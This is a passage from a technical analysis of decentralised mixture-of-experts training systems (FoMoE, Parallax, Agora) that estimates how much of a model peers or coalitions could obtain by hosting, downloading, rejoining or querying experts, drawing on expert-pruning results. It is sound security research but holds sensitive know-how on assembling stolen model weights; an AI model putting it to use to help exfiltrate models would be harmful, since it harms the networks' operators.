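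Sani and colleagues trained models with 54 million weights to measure quality and used a model with 150 million to measure speed. Skipping absent experts made training up to 1.4 times faster on eight GPUs. They used formulas to estimate the costs of larger configurations with 2, 13 and 100 billion weights, which they did not train. Their cost model also used set values for the speed and delay of the long-distance links.

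In the quality tests, fixed placement did better than random placement, although all the sites drew on similar data, so there was little to gain from reshuffling. Lower overlap saved traffic but made predictions worse, and an overlap of about 4 gave the best balance. The runs with complete copies used two, four or eight sites. At an overlap of 4, each site holds half of the experts when there are eight sites and all of them when there are four.

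The 54-million-weight model is also a weak test of expert sharding. It has four layers, a width of 256, and eight experts per layer with an inner width of 128. Its experts therefore hold about 2 million weights, or 4% of the total, and nearly all the rest must be the embedding table. Leaving every expert out of the exchange would reduce traffic by only about 4%. Sani and colleagues report savings of up to 1.42 times over efficient methods that send the whole model, which presumably depend on larger configurations or other settings. They also report a 45-fold saving over training that synchronises at every step, but most of that would come from synchronising less often, as DiLoCo does.

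FoMoE depends on sites that cooperate. Sani and colleagues assume identical hardware and reliable connections, and a slow site delays the others. They list contributions in traffic, memory, speed and stable training.

### Parallax: small stand-ins for absent experts

Durbin's scheme also gives each trainer only some of the experts, but it fills the gaps. For every expert that it doesn't own, a trainer keeps a much smaller stand-in that accepts the same inputs and imitates the outputs. An expert in the 20-billion-weight model and its stand-in compute:

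Expert: E(x) = ReLU(xW₁)² W₂

Stand-in: Ê(x) = ReLU(xA)² B

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the square applies to each number separately. The expert and the stand-in each take in 768 numbers and return 768. The expert has an inner width of 3,072 and the stand-in has one of 64, so the stand-in has 1/48 as many weights.

The router picks 16 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token. With four trainers, about four of the chosen experts are on the trainer's own machine and run in full, while stand-ins handle the other twelve. Because the experts keep changing during training, each expert's owner regularly refits its stand-in to the expert's latest inputs and outputs and sends the result to the other trainers, which never update their copies themselves. In the large runs, this happened every five steps.

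A central program, the syncer, combines the trainers' versions of the shared layers. It also combines their routers, and does this at every step because trainers whose routers drift apart would send different kinds of input to the same expert. In Durbin's smaller experiments, the routers agreed on about 96% of the chosen experts at the end of the run when the trainers synchronised at every step, but on only 46% when they synchronised every 64 steps. The routers in Learning@home face the same risk. However, drift does not have to ruin a model. SPES averages its routers only every 50 or 100 steps, and it matched centralised training in the billion-weight test.

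In a second version of Parallax, the trainers also give away the work of updating their experts. While processing text, a trainer records the inputs to an expert and the gradients for its outputs, compresses them, and sends them to an expert worker, a machine that trains one or a few experts at a time. The worker looks for a change Δ to the expert's weights θ that minimises:

⟨g, E(x; θ + Δ) − E(x; θ)⟩ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

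The first term multiplies the recorded gradient g by the change in the expert's output to estimate how much the model's error would change. The second term penalises large changes, because the estimate is reliable only near the current weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A worker needs about 75 megabytes of training data structures per expert and doesn't hold any shared layers or router, so an ordinary gaming computer can take part. This version sends activations across the network again, but in the background, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

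Durbin trained the 20-billion-weight model in both versions and compared it with a single ordinary run on four GPUs. Lower loss means better predictions:

| Run | Loss | Ordinary run after the same amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Four trainers updating their own experts | 3.190 | 3.199 |
| Eight trainers with separate expert workers | 3.252 | 3.148 |

The four-trainer run matched the ordinary one, and the eight-trainer run was 3.3% worse. Durbin did not repeat either run or measure any gain in speed. The runs were also very short for a model of this size. The four-trainer run used 7.9 billion tokens and the longest run about 16 billion, both less than one token per weight, whereas SPES used around 240 tokens per weight for its 2-billion-weight model. Stand-ins may keep up less well once the experts have specialised.

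In theory, dividing the experts among eight trainers cuts each trainer's expert computation to 13% of the usual amount. Total computation falls only by a factor of 2.2 because every trainer still runs all the shared layers. Durbin also started a 176-billion-weight model and ran it for 135 steps, which shows little beyond the software's ability to launch a model of that size.

The result for four trainers suggests that splitting up the experts may not keep the model secret from the trainers. Durbin reports the median of the trainers' validation curves, and each trainer presumably calculated its own curve with the weights on its own machine. If so, a single trainer with a quarter of the experts, a full set of stand-ins and all the shared layers could predict text about as well as the complete ordinary model, at least this early in training. Durbin suggests testing whether stand-ins could replace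 some or all of the real experts in a finished model, to make it cheaper to run. If they could, every trainer would have a working compressed copy of the model.

### Who holds what

Only Zhang, Ding and Low claim to protect anything. They claim to protect each party's data and its own layers, but not to check whether an expert host returns the right answer. Durbin writes that Parallax has no formal guarantee of privacy or of resistance to hostile participants. The runs used managed workers, and Durbin leaves workers that anyone can contribute for future development. Possible safeguards in the draft include limiting the size of an update and giving the same task to several workers.

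| Scheme | Shared layers | Router | Experts | What crosses the network | Protection claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-MoE | Every party, in its own version | Every party, in its own version | One host for each expert | Activations and gradients, for every call to another party's expert | Training data, labels and each party's own layers |
| SPES | Every node | Every node | Every node stores all of them, and one node trains each | Trained weights to the server and the whole model back, every 50 or 100 steps | Not a stated aim |
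| FoMoE | Every site | Every site, either whole or only the columns for its own experts | As many sites as the overlap factor | Shared weights and the weights of experts with several holders, at intervals, plus any reshuffled experts | Not a stated aim |
| Parallax | Every trainer and the syncer | Every trainer and the syncer | One owner for each expert, with stand-ins on the other trainers | Router weights at every step, other shared weights and stand-ins at intervals, and in the second version activations, gradients and expert updates | None |

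## What an expert host holds and can reach, compared with a layer host

The weights that a peer stores are only part of what it can get out of the network. A model's exposure to a peer or coalition is how much of its weights, and of its working ability, they can obtain. There are four routes:

- hosting, in which the network gives the peer weights to store and run;
- fetching, in which the peer downloads weights that others host, from a DHT, a synchronisation round or a coordinator's copy;
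- reassignment, in which the peer later receives a different part of the model and keeps its copy of the old one;
- querying, in which the peer sends inputs to weights that it doesn't hold and records the answers.

Working ability is harder to measure than the number of weights held. Long and colleagues propose measuring it as the computation an attacker needs to produce an equally good model, including any extra training, divided by the computation the network used for the original. A ratio near zero means that an attacker who takes part can get the model with very little additional computation compared with the original. Two coalitions with nearly the same number of weights can have very different ratios, as in the example model.

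### Eight peers out of 32

Suppose 32 peers share the 54-billion-weight model. Under layer sharding, each peer hosts one layer, with its attention, router and all 64 experts, for a total of 1.68 billion weights, or 3.4 gigabytes. A coalition of eight peers holds eight layers, or 24.8% of the weights. The first and last peers in the pipeline also need the embedding table, one to read the text and the other to predict the next token. A random coalition of eight includes at least one of these two peers 44% of the time, and its share is then 25.7%.

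Even then, the coalition cannot run the model end to end. Each layer adds its result to the incoming vector, so the coalition could pass vectors from layer 3 straight to layer 9 without crashing the software. But three quarters of the processing would be missing, including attention, and layer 9 would receive vectors unlike any it received in training.

Under expert sharding, each peer hosts two experts in every layer, or 1.61 billion weights. If every peer is also a trainer, as in Learning@home, each one also has the shared layers and routers, which all tokens pass through. The coalition then holds those parts and 16 of the 64 experts in every layer, a total of 15.6 billion weights, or 28.7% of the model.

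The coalition's share is only about four percentage points larger than under layer sharding, but here it can run a model from input text to prediction. It deletes the router columns for the 48 experts it lacks in each layer, and the router picks the best two of the remaining 16. The quality of the predictions depends on how much the missing experts mattered. A single peer with two experts per layer can do the same. It holds 7.9% of the weights, compared with 3.1% for a layer host.

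The result depends on where the experts and the shared layers go. This table gives four arrangements for the same eight peers:

| Arrangement | Experts held | Shared layers held | Share of all weights | What the coalition can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sharding | All 64 in 8 layers | Attention in the same 8 layers | 24.8% | Eight separate layers |
| Expert sharding, two experts per layer on each peer | 16 of 64 in every layer | All | 28.7% | The whole path from text to prediction, with a quarter of the experts in each layer |
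| Expert sharding, each peer's experts all in one layer | All 64 in 8 layers, none in the other 24 | All | 28.7% | The whole path, with attention alone in 24 layers |
| Expert sharding, two experts per layer on each peer, shared layers withheld | 16 of 64 in every layer | None | 23.8% | Separate experts |

Confining each peer's experts to one layer does not change the number of exposed weights. The coalition can still run the model, because it has attention for every layer and a layer without experts adds nothing after attention. However, the network loses much of the appeal of expert sharding. If a layer's only host goes offline, that layer has no experts, whereas losing a host in the spread-out arrangement removes two of each layer's 64 experts.

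Withholding the shared layers makes a bigger difference. The coalition's 12.9 billion weights are then functions that take in 4,096 numbers and return 4,096 numbers, without the attention layers that produce sensible inputs or the output layer that turns the results into words. This protection depends on every trainer staying out of the coalition. The shared layers are only 4.9% of the weights, but they connect the rest, and a single trainer who joins brings all of them.

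Having trusted trainers run all the shared layers also takes a lot of compute, because those layers account for most of the weights that any one token uses. Putting attention inside the experts, as Ryabinin and Gusev did in their language-model test, would move that work back to the volunteers. The trainers would then keep only the routers, the embeddings and the output layer, about 1% of the example model.

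These figures assume that the network keeps one copy of everything, but any network of home computers needs spare copies. With two copies, each expert host would store four experts per layer, and a random coalition of eight hosts would hold 44% of the experts on average. Under layer sharding, two copies would also give it 44% of the layers, so spare copies raise the coalition's share by the same factor in both schemes.

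The eight peers may also all belong to one person. Ryabinin and Gusev list Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, among the known threats to peer-to-peer systems, and refer readers to DHT designs that resist them. Such a design can keep the DHT's address records accurate, but it doesn't stop one person from running eight expert hosts that all follow the protocol.

### Downloading what others host

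A peer that can download experts may be able to get the whole model regardless of which experts it hosts. If hosts back up their experts to the DHT, as the Learning@home paper describes, a trainer with a 100-megabit connection could download all 103 gigabytes of the example model's experts in 2.3 hours. The trainer already has the shared layers, so it could assemble the whole model without hosting anything or joining a coalition. In SPES, every node already has the whole model. Trainers can't download the experts this way in hivemind because its expert servers don't send out weights.

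A central coordinator concentrates the risk of exposure in one place. FoMoE's sites never see one another's experts if the placement is fixed and the overlap is 1, but Sani and colleagues use a central coordinator for initialisation, broadcasting and aggregation. If that coordinator combines the sites' weights itself, anyone who operates it or breaks into it has a copy of everything it combines. With an overlap of 1, each expert could in principle stay on one site throughout training, but someone would still have to collect the experts afterwards to use the model anywhere else.

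### Agora, where each peer hosts a stage

Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, shows how these routes look in a working layer-sharded network. It is related to Learning@home through its predecessor, Node0. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin credits hivemind as the starting point, including its mixture-of-experts framework, which the company used to host blocks of layers. Such software treats a stage as a large expert that every token has to use.

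*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run that trained Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion weights and no mixture of experts, between 14 May and 23 June 2026. People contributed 330 machines in total, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and at most about 60 took part at once. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second and was 63% as efficient per unit of computing power as a conventional data-centre system. The paper gives the total as 500 billion tokens, while Pluralis Research's own list of runs, *What is Agora?*, gives 531.8 billion.

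The model had 32 layers in seven stages. The first and last stages had six layers each, and the five body stages between them had four each. Contributors could join only the body stages. Pluralis ran the first stage, with the embeddings, and the last, with the output layer, on its own machines. Each body stage had about 900 million weights, or a tenth of the model, so a contributor with one graphics card held a much larger share than one of the 32 peers in the example.

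A body-stage host had access to its stage's weights and optimiser state, the vectors entering and leaving that stage, and the gradients coming back. The vectors were compressed to about a hundredth of their normal size. To join, the host downloaded a checkpoint of its assigned stage from cloud storage, then took part in rounds that averaged 5% of that stage's weights every 20 training steps. Neither the download nor the averaging gave it weights from any other stage. In Node0, by contrast, new machines got their weights from an existing peer, according to Snewin, so contributors had to be willing to give their stage's weights to strangers.

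Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This is true of contributors who kept to one stage, but Pluralis held the whole model throughout the run. It ran every copy of the first and last stages, kept four machines in each body stage, and had its machines save regular checkpoints to its cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that this run was not decentralised and needed particular Pluralis machines. Pluralis Research's *Overview* claims only that no one GPU "has to hold the full model", which concerns memory rather than secrecy.

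In September 2026, Pluralis Research ran a shorter test, Pluralis-13B, with a new architecture. The company's *Training Architecture* gives an example with 13 stages and 50 layers. Each worker can identify its own stage and the machines serving the next one. The company runs a central store that keeps the records peers need to find each other but holds no weights. With more stages, each host holds a smaller share of the model, and an attacker has to collect more shares to get all of it.

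### Collecting parts by rejoining

Of the 612 clients that asked to join Agora's 2026 run, counted by internet address, 208 got in at least once, and 106 of those got in again later. Most presumably returned because a machine had dropped out. The paper doesn't report which stages they received, but the system assigned each arrival to a stage that was short of machines, so a returning client could easily get a different one.

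If each joiner's stage were chosen at random, an attacker would need about 11 joins on average to receive all five body stages. One person could join 11 times in a row or run 11 machines at once. Admitted clients waited a median of 5.8 hours, so 11 joins in a row at that pace would take less than three days of waiting, and the run stayed open for about five weeks.

An attacker could obtain the weights without doing much work, because a contributor arriving with an out-of-date checkpoint spent 400 steps, or more than five hours, receiving averaged weights before any trainer sent it a batch. The software checked that each client ran unmodified code, and the operator could bar a misbehaving account, but neither measure stops a computer's owner from copying a file on it.

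An attacker that obtained all five body stages would have 20 consecutive layers and about 4.5 billion weights, just over half the model. It would still lack the embeddings, the output layer and the 12 layers at the two ends. Reserving the ends for the operator therefore limited the damage from patient attackers, but it required an operator whom everyone trusts.

Long and colleagues suggest assigning machines to stages at random without telling them which stage they have, and perhaps restricting each participant to a single stage. Agora's client, however, displays the assigned stage, according to Pluralis Research. Restricting each participant to one stage would slow an attacker with a single account, but not one who can open new accounts freely.

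### What reshuffling adds

Random placement in FoMoE does the attacker's work for it, because a site receives new experts without having to leave and rejoin. Let f be the share of the experts that a site holds at one time, which is the overlap factor divided by the number of sites. The chance that a particular expert is absent from one draw is 1 − f. If the draws are independent, the chance that it is absent from all of r draws is (1 − f)ʳ, so the share of the experts that the site has held at some point is:

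1 − (1 − f)ʳ

With eight sites and an overlap of 2, f is 1/4. One site will have held 68% of the experts after four draws and 94% after ten. In the 32-peer example, the coalition of eight also has an f of 1/4, while a single peer has 1/32. The next table assumes that the network redraws the assignments of all 32 peers each time, under either scheme:

| Draws | Share of the experts, or of the layers, that the coalition has held | Chance that it has held all 32 layers | Share that a single peer has held |
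|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 3% |
| 4 | 68% | Practically 0 | 12% |
| 10 | 94% | 13% | 27% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 90% | 47% |

Reassignment exposes experts and layers at the same rate, but under layer sharding the coalition has gaps in its pipeline until it holds nearly all the layers. After ten draws it is probably still missing at least one layer, which it would have to skip or train a replacement for. Under expert sharding it has a running model from the first draw, and each further draw adds more experts. Collecting all 2,048 takes about 27 draws, but the coalition has little reason to wait that long.

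Early copies are out of date, because the other peers kept training those experts. By the same formula, after ten draws the coalition has current copies of 25% of the experts, copies from one to three draws ago of 43%, and copies from four to nine draws ago of 26%. It has never held the remaining 6%. Its shared layers are always current, because every site averages them at each synchronisation, but the old experts may no longer suit the vectors that these newer layers produce.

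Whether this matters depends on how far the weights move between draws. SPES matched centralised training even though its nodes used copies of experts up to 100 steps old. Agora gives a rougher guide over a longer interval. Avraham and colleagues compared snapshots of the same stage taken every 500 steps during the run, about seven hours apart. The average weights moved slightly less between snapshots than the copies of a stage on different machines differed from each other at any one moment. An attacker's copy that is a few hundred steps old may therefore be about as close to the current model as two machines in a healthy run are to each other.

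That comparison used a model without experts, and it gives little evidence about copies that are tens of thousands of steps old. Early in training, the weights change quickly, and an old copy comes from a worse model. The step size normally shrinks toward the end of training, so copies from the last few draws should be close to the finished version. The Pluralis run was an exception because it stopped after 60,000 of 154,900 planned steps. Under that schedule, its step size had fallen by only a little over a third from its peak, and the weights were still changing.

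Once training is over, copies of experts no longer go stale, so if the network keeps moving experts between machines while serving the finished model, every copy a peer receives stays exact. Morphing, the repeated scrambling of weights that Long and colleagues propose, would make these copies incompatible. Without morphing, a group that cares about secrecy has good reason to keep experts where they are. It would give up little, since fixed placement also gave better predictions in FoMoE's quality tests, at least when every site had similar data.

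### Asking questions of weights held elsewhere

A trainer in a DMoE system can use experts without receiving them. It can look up every expert in the DHT, send any vector to any of them and record the output. It could learn more from backward requests, because each returned gradient gives the sensitivity of one chosen combination of the expert's outputs to each input. But backward requests also update the expert, so an attacker who sends many of them damages the expert while trying to copy it.

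A trainer can run the complete model with its own shared layers and the hosts' answers for as long as the hosts stay online. The system is meant to allow this, and the only exposure is that the trainer might use this access to build a copy that works without the network. A peer that only hosts experts answers requests without receiving answers itself, but in Learning@home every worker is also a trainer.

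Each expert in the example has 25.2 million weights and returns 4,096 numbers for each input, so an attacker needs at least 6,144 answers to collect as many numbers as there are unknown weights. A real attempt at an exact copy could need far more, but this minimum is small next to normal traffic. In one of Ryabinin and Gusev's benchmarks, a single request carried 2,048 vectors, so three such requests would reach the minimum. A limit on request volume would therefore hinder honest trainers long before it stopped this attacker.

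Imitating an expert from its inputs and outputs is feasible to some degree. The stand-ins in Parallax had 1/48 as many weights as the real experts and imitated them well enough for early training, although the owner of each real expert fitted its stand-in. Long and colleagues made the closest measurement of a hostile attempt. Their attacker needed at least 60% of the tokens that training from scratch would take to make mismatched stages work together, but it started from stolen weights rather than from answers to queries.

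Layer sharding can also allow queries. In the Pluralis-8B run, trainers held no weights and carried every vector from one stage to the next, so a trainer could have sent any vector to any stage and seen the output. Pluralis appears to have run the trainers itself, since it assigned their training text and stopped and restarted them when the text ran out. Contributors only answered requests. Each machine also had to present a signed credential before it could communicate with another, which kept outsiders from querying the stages directly.

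The September architecture has no trainers. Each worker sends its output directly to a machine it selects in the next stage, so a contributor can now feed any vector into that stage. The contributor gets back an acknowledgement and, later, a gradient, but the stage's output goes to the following stage. To see that output, the contributor needs an ally in the following stage, and the machine in between chooses where to send its results according to load. An ally that handles a fifteenth of the following stage's work would see about one output in fifteen.

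## How well a model works when some of its experts are missing

In the 32-peer example, a coalition of eight peers can run the 54-billion-weight model from text to prediction with 16 of the 64 experts in each layer, but this is of little use if the predictions are bad. The claim that expert sharding leaks more usable ability per stolen weight than layer sharding depends on four premises. First, experts overlap in function, so the ones a coalition holds can cover for the ones it lacks. Second, a model can run with any subset of its experts, as long as each layer keeps at least k. Third, quality falls gradually as experts are removed. Fourth, a model missing whole layers does worse than one missing the same share of its experts.

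The second premise is true by design. Most of the evidence on the other premises comes from expert pruning, which is deleting experts from a trained model so that it fits on fewer GPUs. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts hold 116 of the 122 billion weights in Qwen3.5-122B, so deleting half the experts cuts the model from about 240 gigabytes to 125.

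### What the router does without an expert

The simplest way to run a model with missing experts is to delete their columns from the router, so that the next-best experts take their place. In the four-expert example with scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, if the first expert is missing, the third and second run, with shares of 0.62 and 0.38.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, work out the damage. If expert j is missing and expert i replaces it, the main error in the layer's output is:

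gⱼ fⱼ(x) − g′ᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here fⱼ(x) and fᵢ(x) are the two experts' outputs, gⱼ is the missing expert's old share and g′ᵢ is the replacement's new one. The length of this error vector is at most gⱼ(‖fⱼ(x)‖ + ‖fᵢ(x)‖), where double bars denote length. Deleting an expert therefore causes no error on tokens that would not have used it, and little error on tokens where its share was small. Each deletion should cause less error in models that combine many small experts for each token than in models that combine two large ones.

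This is evidence that performance declines gradually when only a few experts are missing. The coalition is much worse off. If all experts are equally popular, it holds both of the experts a token would have used in a given layer only 6% of the time, and neither of them 56% of the time. The errors also pass into the next layer, whose router then uses a distorted vector to choose experts.

### Experts that researchers chose to remove

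Models can lose many of their experts and still work well when researchers choose which ones to remove. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. For each layer, their method looks for the subset of experts whose combined output is closest to the original output on a small set of sample texts, 64 by default. Accuracy was highest with about three quarters of the experts left, and fell below the original model's only after about half were removed.

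In those tests, however, the original model answered only 56% of the questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same model scored 84% in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues, 2026), where it could reason before answering. A pruned copy that matches the original's weaker performance may therefore still fall short of what the original can do.

The choice of method matters a great deal. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also cut Mixtral 8×7B from eight experts per layer to six and compared five ways of picking the six. The averages here cover seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following:

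| Selection method | Average score | Share of the original's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, all eight experts | 66.1% | 100% |
| REAP, which scores experts by router share and output size | 64.5% | 98% |
| EvoESAP, an evolutionary search | 61.6% | 93% |
| Random choice | 53.8% | 81% |
| MESA, which protects the worst-affected subject | 41.6% | 63% |
| Total router preference for each expert | 39.7% | 60% |

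REAP, by Lasby and colleagues, and MESA, by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, are methods for choosing which experts to remove. MESA was built for models such as gpt-oss, whose router spreads tokens almost evenly over the experts. On Mixtral, MESA did worse than REAP and worse than choosing at random. On Google's Gemma 4 26B, MESA did better than REAP. Removing a quarter of that model's experts lowered its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 76% to 72% with MESA and to 36% with REAP. Anyone with the whole model can try several methods and keep the best result.

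Tseng and colleagues compared five methods on three models, at six pruning rates from 10% to 50%. They argue that experts work in groups. Certain pairs process the same tokens far more often than chance would predict, so deleting one expert also disrupts its partners. In GLM-4.5-Air, a pair's joint contribution, by their measure, averaged a third of a single expert's contribution. Their own method, HOPE, which accounts for these pairs, had an average rank of 1.58 among the five methods at the highest pruning rates, against 2.42 for REAP. Deleting the least-used experts came last in 43 of 54 comparisons. The dependence between paired experts is a problem for the coalition, because a random quarter of the experts contains both members of any given pair only about 6% of the time.

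Very large models also seem to tolerate pruning. Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B and of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and reported losses of at most 2% on code generation.

The example coalition holds a quarter of the experts, so the closest tests remove 75%. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, did this to three models and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Their method, OptEP, picks the experts that together best reproduce each layer's output. They can then adjust the weights of the experts that remain:

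| Model | Whole model | Random quarter | Quarter chosen by REAP | Quarter chosen by OptEP | OptEP with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 96.4% | 0.0% | 76.1% | 83.5% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | 0.7% | 84.1% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 97.9% | 1.4% | 75.9% | 80.5% | 86.9% |

Qwen3-235B is nearly as good at mathematics with a well-chosen quarter of its experts as with all of them. But Markovic-Voronov and colleagues chose those experts using solved mathematics problems and then tested only mathematics, so each pruned model is specialized. Programming needed more experts. With 37.5% of them, the best version of Qwen3-235B solved 56% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, against 67% for the whole model. Lasby and colleagues mention that Koishekenov and colleagues removed up to 80% of a translation model's experts in 2023 without retraining it.

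Accuracy can also drop suddenly as more experts are removed. Qwen3-235B scored 93.2% on MATH-500 when Markovic-Voronov and colleagues kept the most-used half of its experts, but only 0.3% when they kept the most-used 37.5%.

### Experts that nobody chose

The results in the random-quarters column are the main objection to the leakage argument. A pruner runs the whole model, measures every expert and chooses which to keep, whereas a coalition gets the experts that the network assigned to its members.

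Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work on Huawei's cloud service, report the most encouraging result for such a coalition in *ReviveMoE*. To test whether a model can keep running after a processor fails and takes its experts with it, they disabled every nth expert in DeepSeek-V3, using the same expert numbers in every layer, and let the router pick the next best. Expert numbers have no meaning, so this should resemble a random assignment. The average score over ten tests was 68.3% for the whole model, 67.9% with 1/32 of the experts missing, 64.1% with a quarter missing and 63.1% with half missing. Disabling the half that each test used most lowered the average to 54.2%.

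Other models did much worse after random removal. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in words. The gpt-oss figures come from Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, and those for Mixtral, GLM and Qwen3 from Markovic-Voronov and colleagues:

| Model | Experts per layer | Share removed | Test | Whole model | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 50%, every second expert | GSM8K | 64.1% | 52.3% |
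| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 25% | GSM8K | 88.9% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 25% | AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 33.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 8 | 25% | GSM8K | 47.6% | 20.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 8 | 50% | GSM8K | 47.6% | 3.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 25% | LiveCodeBench | 65.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 128 | 25% | LiveCodeBench | 60.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 128 | 25% | LiveCodeBench | 66.7% | 0.0% |

Both Qwen3 models have many small experts, but they still lost all their programming ability when a random quarter of those experts were missing. With the best-chosen quarter removed instead, they matched the full model or came close to it.

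Part of the reason may be that a model has a few experts it cannot do without. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies three among the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B, in layers 1, 2 and 3. Removing these three cut the model's score on MATH-500 from 88% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it reached its output limit. Removing three random experts made no difference. Removing ten such critical experts from DeepSeek-R1, which has 15,677 experts, cut its score from 97.6% to 4%.

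Su and colleagues trace the effect to the first token of the text. For that token, a super expert produces a few enormous values, which stay in the token's vector through the later layers. Attention in those layers then puts much of its weight on the first token, whatever the text is about. Removing the super experts weakens this pattern by around 90% or more, which affects all later tokens.

A random draw that keeps three quarters of the experts has a 42% chance of keeping all three of Qwen3-30B's super experts. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues made three draws, and the chance that every one lost at least one super expert is about 19%. Super experts alone could therefore explain the zeros, but this is fairly unlikely, and losing many ordinary experts at once probably contributes too. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that two Qwen variants also collapsed when half their experts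 were removed based on frequency of use. Super experts were a suspected cause, so the test was repeated with them kept.

A coalition may be able to benefit from the super experts without holding them. Because the first token's vector depends only on that token, a super expert receives the same input at that position whenever texts begin with the same marker. A trainer in a Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts (DMoE) layer could send that input once, record the output and add it to the first token's vector from then on. None of these studies tried this, and super experts may also be useful on other tokens.

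The type of test also explains some of the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Nine of Li and colleagues' ten tests are multiple-choice, and guessing scores 25% or 50% on most of them. In the tests on Qwen3, the model had to write out long solutions, where one early mistake can make the rest wrong. Su and colleagues found that removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B cut its score from 78% to 56% on MMLU but almost to zero on MATH-500. However, DeepSeek-V3 also had to write out its answers on GSM8K, and it kept about four fifths of its score there with half the experts gone. Its always-active experts, which Li and colleagues left in place, may have helped. GLM-4.5-Air also has such experts, and it did better than the Qwen3 models after random removal. Li and colleagues also tried only one pattern of missing experts for each share removed, and that pattern may have spared experts that another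 would have removed.

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, can improve even when removing experts makes the model worse at solving problems. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed a random quarter of gpt-oss-20b's experts, its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 126 to 41, but its AIME score fell by more than half. Mixtral's perplexity rose after pruning, as expected. The loss figures for Parallax measure the same thing as perplexity, so although a trainer with small stand-ins for the missing experts matched the ordinary run on loss, this does not show that it could solve problems equally well.

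The best guess is that a coalition with a single random quarter of the experts has a model that produces fluent text at most and fails at long problems. If the network keeps reshuffling experts, the eight peers have held 94% of them after ten draws and can then choose which to keep, as researchers do when pruning a model. If volunteers can pick which experts to host, an attacker can pick the useful ones, since every trainer can roughly rank experts by counting how often its router selects each one. Keeping the most-used half was enough for Qwen3-235B to score 93% on MATH-500. A network that wants secrecy should therefore assign experts at random and keep the assignments fixed.

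### Missing layers

The leakage argument also assumes that a coalition does worse with missing layers than with missing experts, and the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A coalition can skip a missing layer just as it can a missing expert. Gromov and colleagues showed in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) that some open models lose little accuracy on question-answering tests until up to half of their layers are removed, provided they are then trained a little more. Those models had ordinary feed-forward networks instead of experts.

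Layers and experts therefore seem similarly dispensable when half of them are removed and researchers choose which half. Gromov and colleagues also chose which layers to delete, mostly from the later part of the model, so the objection about choice applies to layers too. A fair comparison would run the same mixture-of-experts model with only a random quarter of its layers, then with only a random quarter of its experts, and test both on something like MATH-500. None of the studies here did that.

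Super experts do not decide the comparison either, because the odds are similar in both cases. Eight random layers out of 32 include three particular early layers 1.1% of the time, and a random quarter of the experts includes three particular experts 1.6% of the time.

A patient attacker may not need every layer. After ten reassignments, a coalition of eight has held all but about two of the 32 layers on average. If the missing layers are late ones, the coalition can probably skip them with little loss of quality, so missing layers protect the model less than they seem to. If an early layer is missing, the damage could be severe. Expert sharding therefore helps an attacker mainly in the first few assignments, when half of the experts may give it a usable model but half of the layers would leave long gaps.

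### Repairing the gaps

An attacker with a poor subset can try to improve it. The weight adjustment in Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' table is a cheap form of repair. Going through the model one layer at a time, they change the weights of the remaining experts to minimise:

average of ‖y(x) − ŷ(x)‖² + λ Σₑ ‖θ′ₑ − θₑ‖²

Here y(x) is the output of the complete layer, ŷ(x) is the output of the reduced layer, and θₑ and θ′ₑ are the old and new weights of expert e. The second term keeps the experts close to what they learned in training, and λ sets its strength. For the Qwen3 and GLM models, the procedure used 524,288 tokens of sample text, with 25 or 50 steps per layer, on four or eight data-centre GPUs. It raised the score of Qwen3-235B with a quarter of its experts from 91.9% to 94.7%. Mixtral's GSM8K score with half its experts rose from 12.9% to 28.2%, still far below the full model's 47.6%.

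The procedure needs the output of the complete layer. A coalition in a pipeline can't get this for layers it doesn't hold, but a trainer in a DMoE network can get it through ordinary forward requests. In the example model, running 524,288 tokens through all the layers takes 33.6 million expert calls. If the coalition answers a quarter of them itself, the rest move 206 gigabytes in each direction, which takes 4.6 hours at 100 megabits per second. So collecting the data is not an obstacle. But the method starts from a good subset of experts, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues say it is unlikely to reverse large gaps left by the selection. They did not test it on random subsets.

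The coalition could also train small replacements for the missing experts, fitting them to the real experts' outputs while the network is online. In the example, the coalition lacks 1,536 experts totaling 38.7 billion weights, and replacements as small as those in Parallax would need only 1.6 gigabytes in total. How well they would copy a fully trained expert is an open question.

Without access to the network, the coalition would have to train new experts on text. The shared layers and the experts it holds would give it a head start, but it would still lack 38.7 billion weights, 71% of the model. The pruning studies do not measure how much text this training would take.

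### Whether training with failures makes experts interchangeable

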